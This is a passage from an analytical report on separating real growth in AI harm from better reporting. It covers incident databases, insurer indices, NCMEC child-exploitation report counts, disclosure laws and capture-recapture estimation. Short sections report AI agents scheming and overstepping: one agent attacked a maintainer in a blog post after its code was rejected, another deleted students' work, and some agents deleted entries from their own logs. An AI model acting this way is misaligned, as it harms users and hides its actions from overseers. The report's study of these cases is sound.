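Adjusting for searches makes sense if attention leads people to report incidents they would otherwise have ignored. A film about deepfakes might prompt journalists to look for cases without causing any new ones. But harm also causes searches. When fake images of Taylor Swift spread in January 2024, people searched for "deepfake" because something harmful had happened. Adjusting for those searches would remove part of the harm the researchers were trying to measure.

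The error could be large. In the model, a rise in searches of one standard deviation, about 24 points on Google's 100-point scale, goes with 1.88 times as many incidents. Suppose a real wave of fraud doubles the number of incidents in a month, and news of it raises searches by that amount. The model would attribute most of the increase to publicity, and the estimated risk would rise by only 6% (2 ÷ 1.88 = 1.06).

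The estimated effect of searches is uncertain (p = 0.121). Its 95% margin of error runs from about 0.85 to 4.2, so the data are compatible with no effect. Search interest may also fail to reflect attention that matters for the database. An editor who spends a week reading local news from Kosovo can add many incidents without affecting worldwide Google searches. Adjusting for searches can therefore remove real harm in one month and leave in extra reporting in another.

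The small numbers make it especially hard to judge particular policies. Abraham and colleagues compared the three months before TikTok changed its rules in August 2020 with the three months after, and found a statistically significant fall in risk. At the rates of the time, each period would have contained about one incident.

### An index of incidents and an index of use

Insurers have made a broader attempt, because they need to know whether to charge customers by how much they use AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) combines several measures of problems with generative AI into one index and several measures of its use into another. The analysis is by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI being insurable.

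| Incident index | Usage index |
|---|---|
| AIID incidents involving generative or other frontier AI | Monthly users of Google's Gemini |
| OpenAI's moderation actions, complaints received and child-protection reports | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
| Anthropic's account bans and child-protection reports | Daily messages to ChatGPT |
| Lawsuits involving such systems | Text processed by AI models, in tokens (words or parts of words) |
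| | Business spending on AI models, counted twice |

Both indices start at 1 in 2023. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Incidents roughly doubled each year, while use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years.

Trout and colleagues tested the result by leaving out one or two components at a time. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 combinations. The exception left out both the AIID and the lawsuits, so the incident index included only disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. The ratio then rose sharply, at least partly because the companies had published little or nothing for 2023.

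Missing data may affect the other results as well. Trout and colleagues describe each index as a simple average, but their figures don't fit that description. Removing the AIID raises the incident index from 3.77 to 5.94. Taking one number out of an average of four can raise it by at most a third, to 5.03, unless that number is negative. The usage index has the same problem, rising from 19.26 to 33.58 without ChatGPT's weekly users. The exact fall of 80% is therefore doubtful. The direction is more reliable, because it also appears when individual series are compared. AIID incidents roughly doubled and lawsuits tripled while business spending grew 25-fold.

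These tests show that no single component produces the fall, but they cannot rule out an error that several components share. Incidents per use equal the rate of harm multiplied by the probability that a harm is recorded, and both may have changed. For news-based incidents to keep up with use, journalists and the AIID's editors would have had to record about 19 times as many in 2025 as in 2023, which was far beyond their capacity. If they recorded only twice as many because they could not handle more, incidents per use would have fallen sharply even if AI had become no safer. Trout and colleagues list growing under-reporting as a bias and suspect that it far outweighs the effect of extra media attention.

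Counts based on company disclosures can rise because protection has improved. A company that invests in detection will ban more accounts and remove more content, and many of those actions prevent harm. One-off decisions also affect the count. Trout and colleagues left out a mass removal of shared ChatGPT links that made up more than 80% of the actions OpenAI took on its own initiative in 2024. That was reasonable, since the removal resulted from a policy change, but including the links would have produced a very different trend.

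The only comparison within a single company shows much less improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation measure grew by a factor of 5.1 and messages to ChatGPT by a factor of 5.8, so the ratio of the first to the second fell by 12.5%. Better detection could be hiding a larger fall in harm. Still, the result suggests that the steep decline in the combined index is due in large part to the choice of components.

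A mixed index can also fall because people find more harmless uses for AI. Suppose a million conversations about medicine produce 100 serious errors, and the next year people also make nine million recipe requests, which produce none. Errors per conversation drop by 90%, although medical advice is as dangerous as before. The usage index is vulnerable to this because, for example, Google now runs AI on every search. The chatbot study is less vulnerable because it compares conversations about suicide only with other conversations about suicide. A narrow denominator is harder to estimate, but a change in the resulting rate is much more likely to reflect a change in safety.

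### When lower risk still means more harm

Total harm falls only if harm per use shrinks faster than use grows. Conversations about suicide tripled, so the share with inadequate responses would have had to drop to 20%, rather than to 33%, to keep their number constant. Use grew much more in the insurance figures, by a factor of 19, so incidents per use would have had to fall by 95% to keep the number of incidents constant. The estimated fall was 80%, which is a large improvement if real, but incidents still nearly quadrupled.

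Mengesha and colleagues point out that a full account should also subtract the harm AI prevents, for instance when a chatbot persuades someone to seek help. They do not attempt this in their estimates.

Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe even as incidents become rarer per use. In their examples, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy in 2022, and in 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google, saying that AI-generated claims had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. By 2026 there were several lawsuits over deaths.

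A few chosen examples are weak evidence of a trend in severity. More use would also make the worst incidents worse even if the typical incident stayed the same, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest in a village. But insurers and victims bear the losses from those incidents whatever their cause. If incidents per use fell by half while the average loss per incident tripled, losses per use would rise by 50%.

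### Why deliberate misuse is harder to measure

Miles and conversations accumulate as people do things they want to do, so it is reasonable to measure harm per mile or per conversation. Fraud and hacking have no such neutral unit. Attempts, the obvious candidate, are hard to count because attackers do not announce them and victims often do not notice the ones that fail.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms but had to give up. In data from the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at these firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The size of most victims was unknown, and the organisations supplying the data changed from year to year. No source showed how many attacks had taken place.

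Investment scams that use deepfakes also can't be classified, although their harm is somewhat better documented. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, and reported losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. There is no earlier figure to compare, because 2025 was the first year in which the FBI's annual report had a section on AI. Most victims never complain. Older surveys suggest that fewer than 5% of people caught by mass-market fraud report it to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation.

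Even with a perfect count of victims, the answer would depend on the denominator. The table uses all investment fraud complaints as its measure of harm. The growth in attempts is invented, because nobody knows the true figure.

| Denominator | Growth in denominator | Change in complaints per unit |
|---|---|---|
| US adults online | none | up 52% |
| Attempted frauds | doubled | down 24% |
| Attempted frauds | quadrupled | down 62% |

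The number of online adults, about 249 million, is easy to find but has hardly changed since 2023, so dividing by it adds almost no information to the raw count. Mengesha and colleagues think even a crude estimate of how many people fraudsters approached would be more useful. They consider it more likely than not that attempts grew faster than successful frauds, which would make the harm "mitigating".

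Dividing harm by use would be misleading for fraud, because AI makes fraud more harmful largely by making attempts cheaper. If a gang uses AI to contact ten times as many people and half as large a share of them fall for it, five times as many people lose money, but harm per attempt falls by half. Dividing by the number of attempts hides the main way AI increases harm, which is by increasing that number.

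## Searches, scanning and legal duties that raise AI counts

Counts of fraud miss most cases because few victims complain. Automated scanning, by contrast, can raise counts. In 2025, one company's scan added more than a million reports to the count kept by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC collects reports of suspected online child sexual exploitation, which US companies must file when they become aware of it. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

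### A million reports from one scan

Before training its AI models, Amazon scans the images and videos it gathers from the public web. Software reduces each file to a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known illegal images. Amazon accepted even loose matches to avoid missing anything, a spokesperson explained in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). In 2025 the scan produced 1,098,047 reports. After human review, Amazon concluded that 99.6% of them were false alarms and retracted all but 4,376.

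A low error rate can produce this many false alarms if the scan is large enough. Amazon scanned "billions" of items. If it scanned two billion, it wrongly flagged about one harmless item in 1,800.

Amazon accounts for about three quarters of the increase in AI-linked reports from 2024 to 2025. Its AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. Its total therefore grew by about 1.07 million, while all AI-linked reports grew by 1.43 million.

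Amazon's reports counted as AI-related because the company had gathered the files to train AI. None of the reports concerned AI-generated material, and Amazon removed the files before training. The evidence clearly favours more searching over more harm as the explanation for this part of the increase.

### One checkbox for several kinds of report

NCMEC's reporting form has a single box marked "Generative AI", so the totals combine different kinds of reports. Pfefferkorn and fellow researchers learned from interviews that companies tick the box when a file is AI-generated, when it is a known image from training data, or when a user has typed a request or uploaded a file to an AI service.

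In July 2025, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, and presented the number as a surge in AI-generated images. A press release for a Senate bill later cited the article. But Amazon had filed 380,000 of those reports and OpenAI 75,000, leaving about 30,000 from everyone else.

The misunderstanding lasted until January 2026, when Bloomberg reported what the Amazon filings were. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon had supplied neither the files nor their hashes, and that it had only just learned of the false positives. Pfefferkorn thought both organisations were at fault, because NCMEC designs the form and had known for at least a year that companies used the box in different ways.

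NCMEC now breaks the 2025 reports down like this:

| Type of report | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scan of training data | 1,100,000 |
| Other scans of training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated material | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Users putting an existing illegal file into an AI tool without a text prompt | 145,000 |
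| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |
| Role of AI unclear | 133,000 |

The categories other than Amazon's add up to 330,000. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) gives a higher total, but the role of AI is unclear in more than 200,000 cases. The 2024 figure of 67,000 is also uncertain because it may include some or all of Amazon's 30,759. Depending on the figures used, AI-linked reports from everyone else grew between fivefold and elevenfold.

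This growth could come from more abuse, more people using AI tools, or more companies checking what those people upload. The largest identified category, with 145,000 reports, exists only because AI companies check uploads. The evidence does not favour one explanation over the others.

Comparisons with 2023 are even less reliable. EconoTimes reports that Childlight, a child-safety institute, calculated an increase of more than 8,400% from 2023 to 2025, while cautioning that reporting practices affect the figures. NCMEC began tracking AI only in January 2023, and its form had no option to flag a file as AI-generated until that October.

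The same system also misses a lot of real harm. By the end of 2025, NCMEC's staff had labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had flagged just over 11,000. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 direct victims identified in 2024 and 2025.

Amazon's scan did not inflate the count of AI-generated material published by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline. The IWF identified 8,029 such images and videos in 2025, up 14%, according to *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026). NCMEC's total grew 22-fold in the same year. The IWF then found more AI-generated images in six months than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) puts the figures at 6,310 for the six months and 4,512 for 2025. The IWF's count also depends on how hard its staff look,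 so it is only rough evidence that growth was modest in 2025 and much faster in 2026.

NCMEC's total could fall in 2026. Amazon says it has improved its scan to cut false positives substantially. If Amazon filed only a few thousand reports and everyone else's doubled from 400,000, the total would still fall by almost half, to about 800,000.

### Apparent scheming in posts on X

Some AI researchers worry about *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. News-based databases contain few cases of scheming because most are technical and hurt nobody. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked instead at X, where people post screenshots of what AI systems have said or done.

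The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts made between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored those from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. Only 895 scored 5 or more. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

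The definition is broad, so an AI system can qualify by disobeying openly or by hiding something. In the highest-scoring case, an agent (an AI system that acts on its own) submitted code to a widely used software project. When the maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking them. Most of the harm in the collection was minor or easy to reverse, although one coding agent deleted a system that held two and a half years of students' work.

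| | First month | Last month | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 |
| Posts reacting negatively to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 |

The second row roughly measures how much people were discussing the subject. Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves 2.9-fold growth that more posts do not explain. Harder searching does not explain it either, because the researchers used the same search terms and scoring model throughout the period.

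Still, the adjustment covers only the number of posts. The score depends on the quality of the evidence, so if users learned to attach clearer screenshots, the incident count would rise even if agents behaved as before. Small changes in scoring could matter a great deal, because 516 of the 698 incidents (74%) scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counts. Scores near that threshold are also uncertain. When two experts scored 52 test posts, their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77.

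Use of agents was growing as well. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents, appeared in November 2025, and developers released several new coding models during the same months. If agent use tripled, that would account for the remaining growth even if no agent became more likely to misbehave. Such events probably did become more common, at least partly because people used agents more. As Shaffer Shane and colleagues say, it is an open question whether agents became more prone to scheming.

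Shaffer Shane and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample is biased. X attracts technology professionals, who may over-report problems with coding tools. Many developers cannot share transcripts because their work is confidential, and less technical users may not realise that anything unusual has happened. The researchers think the true number is almost certainly higher. But some screenshots may be fake, and some incidents may be ordinary mistakes, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder because it misunderstood its instructions.

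The decision to search X affected the count more than the trend did. The search found about 140 incidents a month, while the AI Incident Database (AIID) averaged about 30 a month in 2025 for all kinds of AI harm. Adding the whole collection to the AIID would raise its monthly figures for that period more than fivefold.

### Who gains from disclosing an incident

False alarms caused Amazon few problems at first, because NCMEC had to deal with the reports. By contrast, companies whose own AI has harmed someone usually have an incentive not to disclose it, because disclosure can bring lawsuits, scrutiny from regulators and bad publicity, while a public warning mostly benefits other people.

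*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined what companies disclosed about AI risks in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Listed companies must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers combined three databases, including the AIID and the OECD's monitor, into a set of 9,001 incidents and sorted them into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made filings both before and after the event, so the researchers could check whether the company had disclosed that type of risk.

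In 950 cases, or half, the company mentioned the type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases (1.7%). The test was also lenient, since almost half of the valid matches relied on a sentence about the company's AI in general.

Companies seem more likely to disclose a risk if someone can make them pay for the harm. Their filings covered the risk type in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but in only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation, over which individuals can rarely sue. Companies left the risk out in 42% of fraud and scam cases. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this partly to platforms' legal protection for content posted by others.

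A company could argue that these filings exist to protect investors, and that a misleading image in Google Search matters too little to Alphabet's shareholders to disclose. Allmendinger and colleagues largely accept this and do not treat a missing disclosure as a breach of the law. The study also excludes private companies such as OpenAI and takes its incidents from news-based databases, so the 1.7% does not measure the share of all AI harm that companies disclose.

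Warnings about AI have become much more common. Company filings left out the type of risk involved in 68% of incidents in 2022 but only 26% in the first half of 2026. The share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. A general warning is easy to give and may protect the company. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which share prices fell less after an incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. Admitting to a particular incident offers no such advantage. A count of AI warnings in company filings would therefore have risen sixfold in two years, though it doesn't measure harm.

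Deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work, disclosed less than developers. Companies had warned of the relevant risk in advance in 58% of incidents involving systems they had supplied, compared with 24% when they had only deployed the system. A deployer may not know why a system failed, because the developer often holds the records and has reasons to keep them private. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that voluntary databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.

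Victims may gain compensation or protect others by speaking out, but they give up privacy, and those with small losses have little reason to speak out. Once a case reaches court, publicity can help a litigant because it may bring forward other victims and increase the pressure to settle, though a litigant who settles may no longer have a reason to keep talking.

Journalists gain most from reporting incidents that are new, emotional or deadly, so public counts are likely to grow fastest for harms with both an identifiable victim and a good story. Journalists can also gain from correcting a misleading count, as Bloomberg did.

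### What the new laws require

Mandatory reporting changes these incentives by making silence risky. In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Mengesha and colleagues describe the duty as applying to both providers and deployers, who report serious incidents to national authorities. An incident is "serious" if it causes any of the following:

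- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The deadline for reporting an incident is two days for disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases, according to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

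California's SB 53 applies only to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition covers catastrophic harm, as well as deaths and injuries from a stolen model or from loss of control over one. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Nobody needs to have been hurt in that last case, so California's law includes some near misses, while the EU's definition requires actual harm.

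New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027 and uses California's definition. An earlier version set much higher thresholds, such as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage.

None of these laws would give the public a list of incidents. In May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found that the EU's authorities had no mandate to combine the reports or publish them, and that the two American laws did not require public disclosure.

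### Which rules would produce a step in public counts

A new duty raises a public count only if it leads to more reports and somebody publishes them. Both happened in the United States after the REPORT Act of 2024 required companies to tell NCMEC about online enticement and child sex trafficking, as they already did about abuse images. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* shows that reports of enticement rose 158% in 2025 and reports of trafficking rose 323%. NCMEC credits the law with revealing trafficking that companies had not reported before. But it also describes the rise in enticement reports as "staggering", and the totals cannot show how much of either increase was new abuse. The federal crash-reporting order for self-driving cars likewise created a public record of crashes that newspapers had ignored.

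The AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act should produce more reports, but not a comparable jump in public counts. The AIID and the OECD's monitor rely mainly on the news, so confidential reports to officials do not add to their counts. The press might cover an investigation or a fine months later, so any effect would probably be small and gradual.

Even if officials published every report, the American laws would add few cases, because they apply to a handful of developers and to extreme events. They would not cover nearly all the apparent scheming that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected. Most of those agents misled or disobeyed their users, whereas the California definition requires deception of the developer and a materially higher catastrophic risk. Article 73 covers many more companies and more ordinary harm, so publishing its reports could cause a sudden, visible rise in the counts.

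The AI Act also requires companies to monitor their systems after release, and those that monitor more closely will find more to report. But automated monitoring will not catch everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents.

A rule about company filings could have a much larger effect on public counts. Some researchers have proposed that companies disclose AI incidents on Form 8-K, the public notice they file with the SEC after important events. Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied. If a rule had required companies to report all of them, companies would have disclosed 58 times as many incidents, with no additional harm.

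Changes to forms and definitions can also make counts rise or fall suddenly. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it is modernising its system to allow more detailed reports. If the new form separates AI-generated images from scans of training data, the count of AI-generated images will be far below the old total for "Generative AI". Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a failure that recurs, or spreads across many people, is one incident or many. A rule on this would also shift counts suddenly.

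## Measurements that can tell more harm from more reporting

Analysts can look for a jump in the count on the date a new reporting rule or form takes effect. Reporting can also improve gradually, as journalists learn to recognise AI harms and victims learn where to complain. To separate this gradual improvement from growing harm, analysts need a second measurement that responds differently to better reporting than to more harm.

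### Deaths and other outcomes that are hard to miss

Counting deaths is the simplest test. Officials register almost every death, so better reporting should add few new ones. If harm is growing, deaths should rise along with everything else, but if only reporting is improving, they should stay roughly level while recorded minor harms multiply.

But a register can include a death and still miss its cause. Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland (2022), in *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, linked four Norwegian registers of people killed in accidents at work on land between 2000 and 2003. The law required employers to report these deaths to the labour inspectorate, but the inspectorate had registered only 171 of the 246 that appeared in at least one register. It missed deaths on the roads, in health and social services, and in the military. If it had closed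 this gap over the next four years, its count would have risen by 44% without any increase in deaths.

Although Norwegian death certificates have a box for accidents at work, the mortality register listed only 141 of the 246 deaths as work accidents. A chatbot's part in a suicide is much harder to establish. Death counts therefore work best as a test of whether harm is rising when the AI system's involvement is obvious, as in a robotaxi crash.

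Deaths are also few. If there are 10 one year and 20 the next, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. A steady number of deaths is also no evidence about harms that rarely kill, such as fraud.

### The severity mix

Conflict researchers have used severity to test whether better reporting explains a trend. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026) recounts a dispute over a study that found more violence in parts of Africa with mobile phone coverage. A critic objected that phones might help reporters hear about violence. If so, the link should have disappeared among the deadliest events, which people tend to report with or without phones. The link remained, which favours a real increase in violence.

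The same reasoning applies to AI incidents. Suppose a database records 45 severe and 200 minor cases in one year, then 45 severe and 600 minor cases in the next. The total grows 2.6-fold. Suppose also that the database captures 90% of severe cases, which means about 50 occurred each year. If harm of every kind had tripled, the database would have recorded about 135 severe cases in the second year. It is more likely that the database captured 10% of about 2,000 minor cases in the first year and 30% in the second. Alternatively, only minor harm may have tripled, perhaps because many people began using a product that can embarrass them but not injure them.

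The test fails if the database was also missing many severe cases. All three rows below produce the same record of 45 severe cases in each year:

| Severe cases captured, year one | Severe cases captured, year two | Actual severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50, then 50 |
| 30% | 90% | 150, then 50 |
| 90% | 30% | 50, then 150 |

In the second row, severe harm fell by two thirds while reporting improved. In the third, it tripled while journalists lost interest.

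Under-recording can also cause a false alarm. The federal reviews of Medicare patients found that American hospitals missed serious events about as often as minor ones. When the share of events the hospitals captured rose from 13.7% to 35.3%, records of both serious and minor events would have grown about 2.6-fold, and the severity test would have wrongly indicated more harm. Before using the test, an analyst needs evidence that the count included nearly all severe cases from the start.

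Data on investment fraud complaints to the FBI are ambiguous. The totals that Mengesha and colleagues collected show that the average loss per complaint fell from about $137,000 in 2024 to $118,000 in 2025, while the number of complaints rose by half. People with smaller losses may have become more willing to complain, or fraudsters may have taken less money from more people. In the 2025 complaints that mentioned AI, the average loss was about $144,000. AI may make scams more damaging, or people who lose more may look harder into how the fraud worked and notice that it used AI.

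Severity ratings can introduce errors. Abraham and colleagues weighted 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID) by severity, from 1 (negligible) to 50 (severe). The unweighted monthly count was flat, while the weighted series rose, though the rise was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.078). But the ratings came from a field on national security impact, and no incident was rated severe, not even the deaths involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018. Rating them severe would add more than 90 points to a total of 180. Both fall in the first half of the series, so the correction would pull the trend downward.

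### Counting by the date of the event

A database can gain many entries in a year because its editors found old cases. Sorting the entries by when the events happened removes this effect but leaves recent months incomplete.

Early counts can be much lower than later ones. Razakason and colleagues studied delays in ACLED, a database of political violence, by downloading a copy every week for 11 months. For the week of 17 June 2024, the copy from 30 June contained 445 events in Africa. By December, the count for that week had risen to 870. An analyst working at the end of June could have wrongly concluded that violence had fallen.

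*Nowcasting* corrects for delays in entering cases by dividing the number entered so far by the share usually entered by that point. If editors usually enter 40% of a quarter's incidents within three months, and they have entered 60 so far, the estimate for the quarter is 150. The corrected series should rise if harm is growing and stay level if editors are only adding more old cases.

The method relies on delays staying the same. Suppose the editors hire help and now enter 80% of incidents within three months. The 60 entries then represent only 75 incidents, but dividing by the old share gives 150, twice the true number. Nowcasting also can't add incidents that nobody ever reports. If newspapers begin to cover a larger share of harm, with the same delays as before, the corrected series will rise just as it would if harm had grown.

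Events with more deaths were also added to ACLED sooner. Where that happens, events from the latest weeks look deadlier on average until the minor ones are added, which could make a severity test misleading.

Even the date of an AI incident is often uncertain. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the date a database gives for an incident is a median of 117 days after the harm began, and more than 485 days after in a quarter of cases. For 865 of the 1,901 incidents they compared with company filings, they had no start date and used the database's date instead. Many incidents could therefore be counted in the wrong year.

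Abraham and colleagues corrected the last six months of their self-driving series and the last four months of their deepfake series for reporting delay. Six months is probably too short for self-driving cars, because the delay curve the team fitted implies that about 18% of reports take longer than that to appear. The correction also does not account for the delay before editors add a case.

Measuring the full delay requires dated copies of the database. ACLED replaces a record's time stamp whenever someone edits it, so Razakason and colleagues could find entry dates only by comparing their weekly downloads. Mengesha and colleagues worked from a saved copy of the AIID with 1,405 incidents. Regularly saved copies would make the same analysis possible for AI incidents.

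### The same search every year

Researchers can run the same search on each year's news so that changes in editors' effort don't affect the trend. They would use the same newspapers, search terms and rules for what counts as an incident, and wait equally long after each year for late articles. If the AI Incident Database (AIID) grew by half but this search found no more cases, the database's editors had probably been searching harder. If both counts grew by half, extra work by the editors could not fully explain the growth.

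Mengesha and colleagues have built part of such a system. Their program has a language model check every database entry against a precisely worded question. It leaves out the latest three months, because reports are still arriving, and logs which model it used so that others can repeat the search. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with four human raters on one question about chatbots averaged 0.81, compared with 0.68 among the raters themselves. With so few raters, this was a basic check. The program searches entries that editors have already collected, so running it on a fixed set of newspapers instead would remove the editors' influence.

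A fixed search still can't distinguish more harm from more news coverage. After Cruise suspended its robotaxis in October 2023, self-driving incidents in the AIID rose slightly, by an amount well within chance, while Cruise's collisions in California's records fell to almost none. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to media coverage. A fixed search of the news would probably have shown the same rise.

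Search terms also go out of date. If journalists stop writing "deepfake" and start writing "AI video", an unchanged search will find fewer cases even though the harm continues. Researchers who update the terms need to run both the old and new searches on at least one shared year to see how much of the change in the count comes from the new terms.

### Estimating a total from two lists

*Capture–recapture* estimates how many cases exist, including those nobody recorded, from the overlap between two incomplete lists. The Danish biologist Carl Georg Johannes Petersen used it in the 1890s to estimate the number of plaice in a fjord. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back, then makes a second catch. If a third of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about a third of all the fish.

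With n₁ cases on the first list, n₂ on the second and m on both, the estimated total is

**N = n₁n₂ ÷ m**

Suppose two lists of AI incidents both grow by half in a year. The overlap shows whether harm grew too:

| | List A | List B | On both | Estimated total | Share captured by A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 200 | 300 | 100 | 600 | 33% and 50% |
| Year two, better reporting | 300 | 450 | 225 | 600 | 50% and 75% |
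| Year two, more harm | 300 | 450 | 150 | 900 | 33% and 50% |

If the lists grew because each captured more of the same 600 cases, they should overlap much more than before. If harm grew and each list still captured the same share of cases, the overlap should grow only as fast as the lists.

The method worked well in Norway. The labour inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths, the mortality register had 141, and 98 were on both, so the estimate was 171 × 141 ÷ 98 = 246. The two registers contained 214 different deaths, so the estimate implied that both had missed 32. Compensation and insurance records contained exactly 32 more. The exact match was partly luck, since pairing the inspectorate with the public compensation register gave 265. All four registers may also have missed some deaths, in which case 246 is too low. But either estimate was much closer to the number of known deaths than the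 inspectorate's own count.

*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which applied the method to two disease databases, sets out four conditions. Researchers must define the population clearly and match cases reliably between the lists. The lists must be independent, and every case must be as likely as any other to appear on a given list.

AI incident databases do not meet the last two conditions. Suppose there are 10,000 harmful events and newspapers cover 1,000 of them. Two databases each independently pick up half of the covered events. Each has 500 events and they share 250, so the formula gives 1,000, which is the number of covered events and a tenth of the real total. The estimate is too low because newspapers have covered every event in either database, so an event in one is far more likely than an average event to be in the other.

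The estimated trend can also be wrong. If there are again 10,000 events the next year but newspapers cover 2,000 of them, each database has 1,000 cases, and 500 appear in both. The estimate doubles to 2,000, although harm has not changed.

Medical databases have a similar problem. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that the doctors who code hospital diagnoses often also report cases to the other registers, which makes the lists overlap too much. It recommends at least three sources, because two are not enough to measure how much the sources depend on each other. In aviation, *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) dropped a planned estimate of unrecorded accidents because its data already included the two lists meant for the comparison.

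Missed matches push the estimate the other way. If researchers fail to recognise 20 of the 100 shared cases in year one, the estimate rises from 600 to 750. This is a risk with the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which sometimes splits one incident into several entries. Allmendinger and colleagues have already done much of the matching by merging duplicates across AIM, the AIID and AIAAIC. But all three collections rely heavily on public reports, so an estimate from their overlap would mostly measure publicised harm. A better second list would come from a source that doesn't depend on the news, such as complaints to a regulator.

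### Random audits of system logs

The nearest AI equivalent of a hospital record review is for a company to audit a random sample of its conversation logs. Trained reviewers would judge whether the system's responses were harmful, without knowing whether anyone had complained. If the harmful share rises, the system has become more dangerous per use. If it stays level while complaints grow faster than use, people are reporting more of the harm. The share of harmful conversations that led to a complaint would also give the capture probability directly.

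OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, but this figure counts users in distress, not harmful responses. It cautions that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the numbers significantly.

Measuring rare harms also requires very large samples. If one conversation in 10,000 does harm, reviewers would find about ten cases in 100,000 conversations. Software can pick out suspicious conversations first, but reviewers need to check a sample of the rest to see what the software missed. If the software improves, it will find more harm in the same conversations, so the company should run the new version on the previous year's sample too.

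A log may not show what happened afterwards. For example, a voice-cloning service's records could include a fake plea for money but not show whether anyone paid. Companies also have no logs for models that people run on their own computers.

Logs of AI agents may also be incomplete. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, notes that agents have deleted entries from their own logs, sometimes without being asked, and that ordinary technical faults also lose records. Theodoro used capture–recapture to estimate how many actions were missing. In the main experiment, Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions while repeatedly shutting down and restarting the software that forwarded two of the logs. A third record showed the final state of the system the agents had worked on, including which files had changed.

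The method's 95% range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 usable runs when it used all three records, and in ten when it used only the two logs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of data problems.

The method can also fail when losses are not random. In separate simulations, the range contained the true number 95% of the time when losses were random, but only 19% of the time when the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the final state could not reveal. The ranges barely widened, so an auditor would have had no sign of the problem.

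### Asking people and organisations

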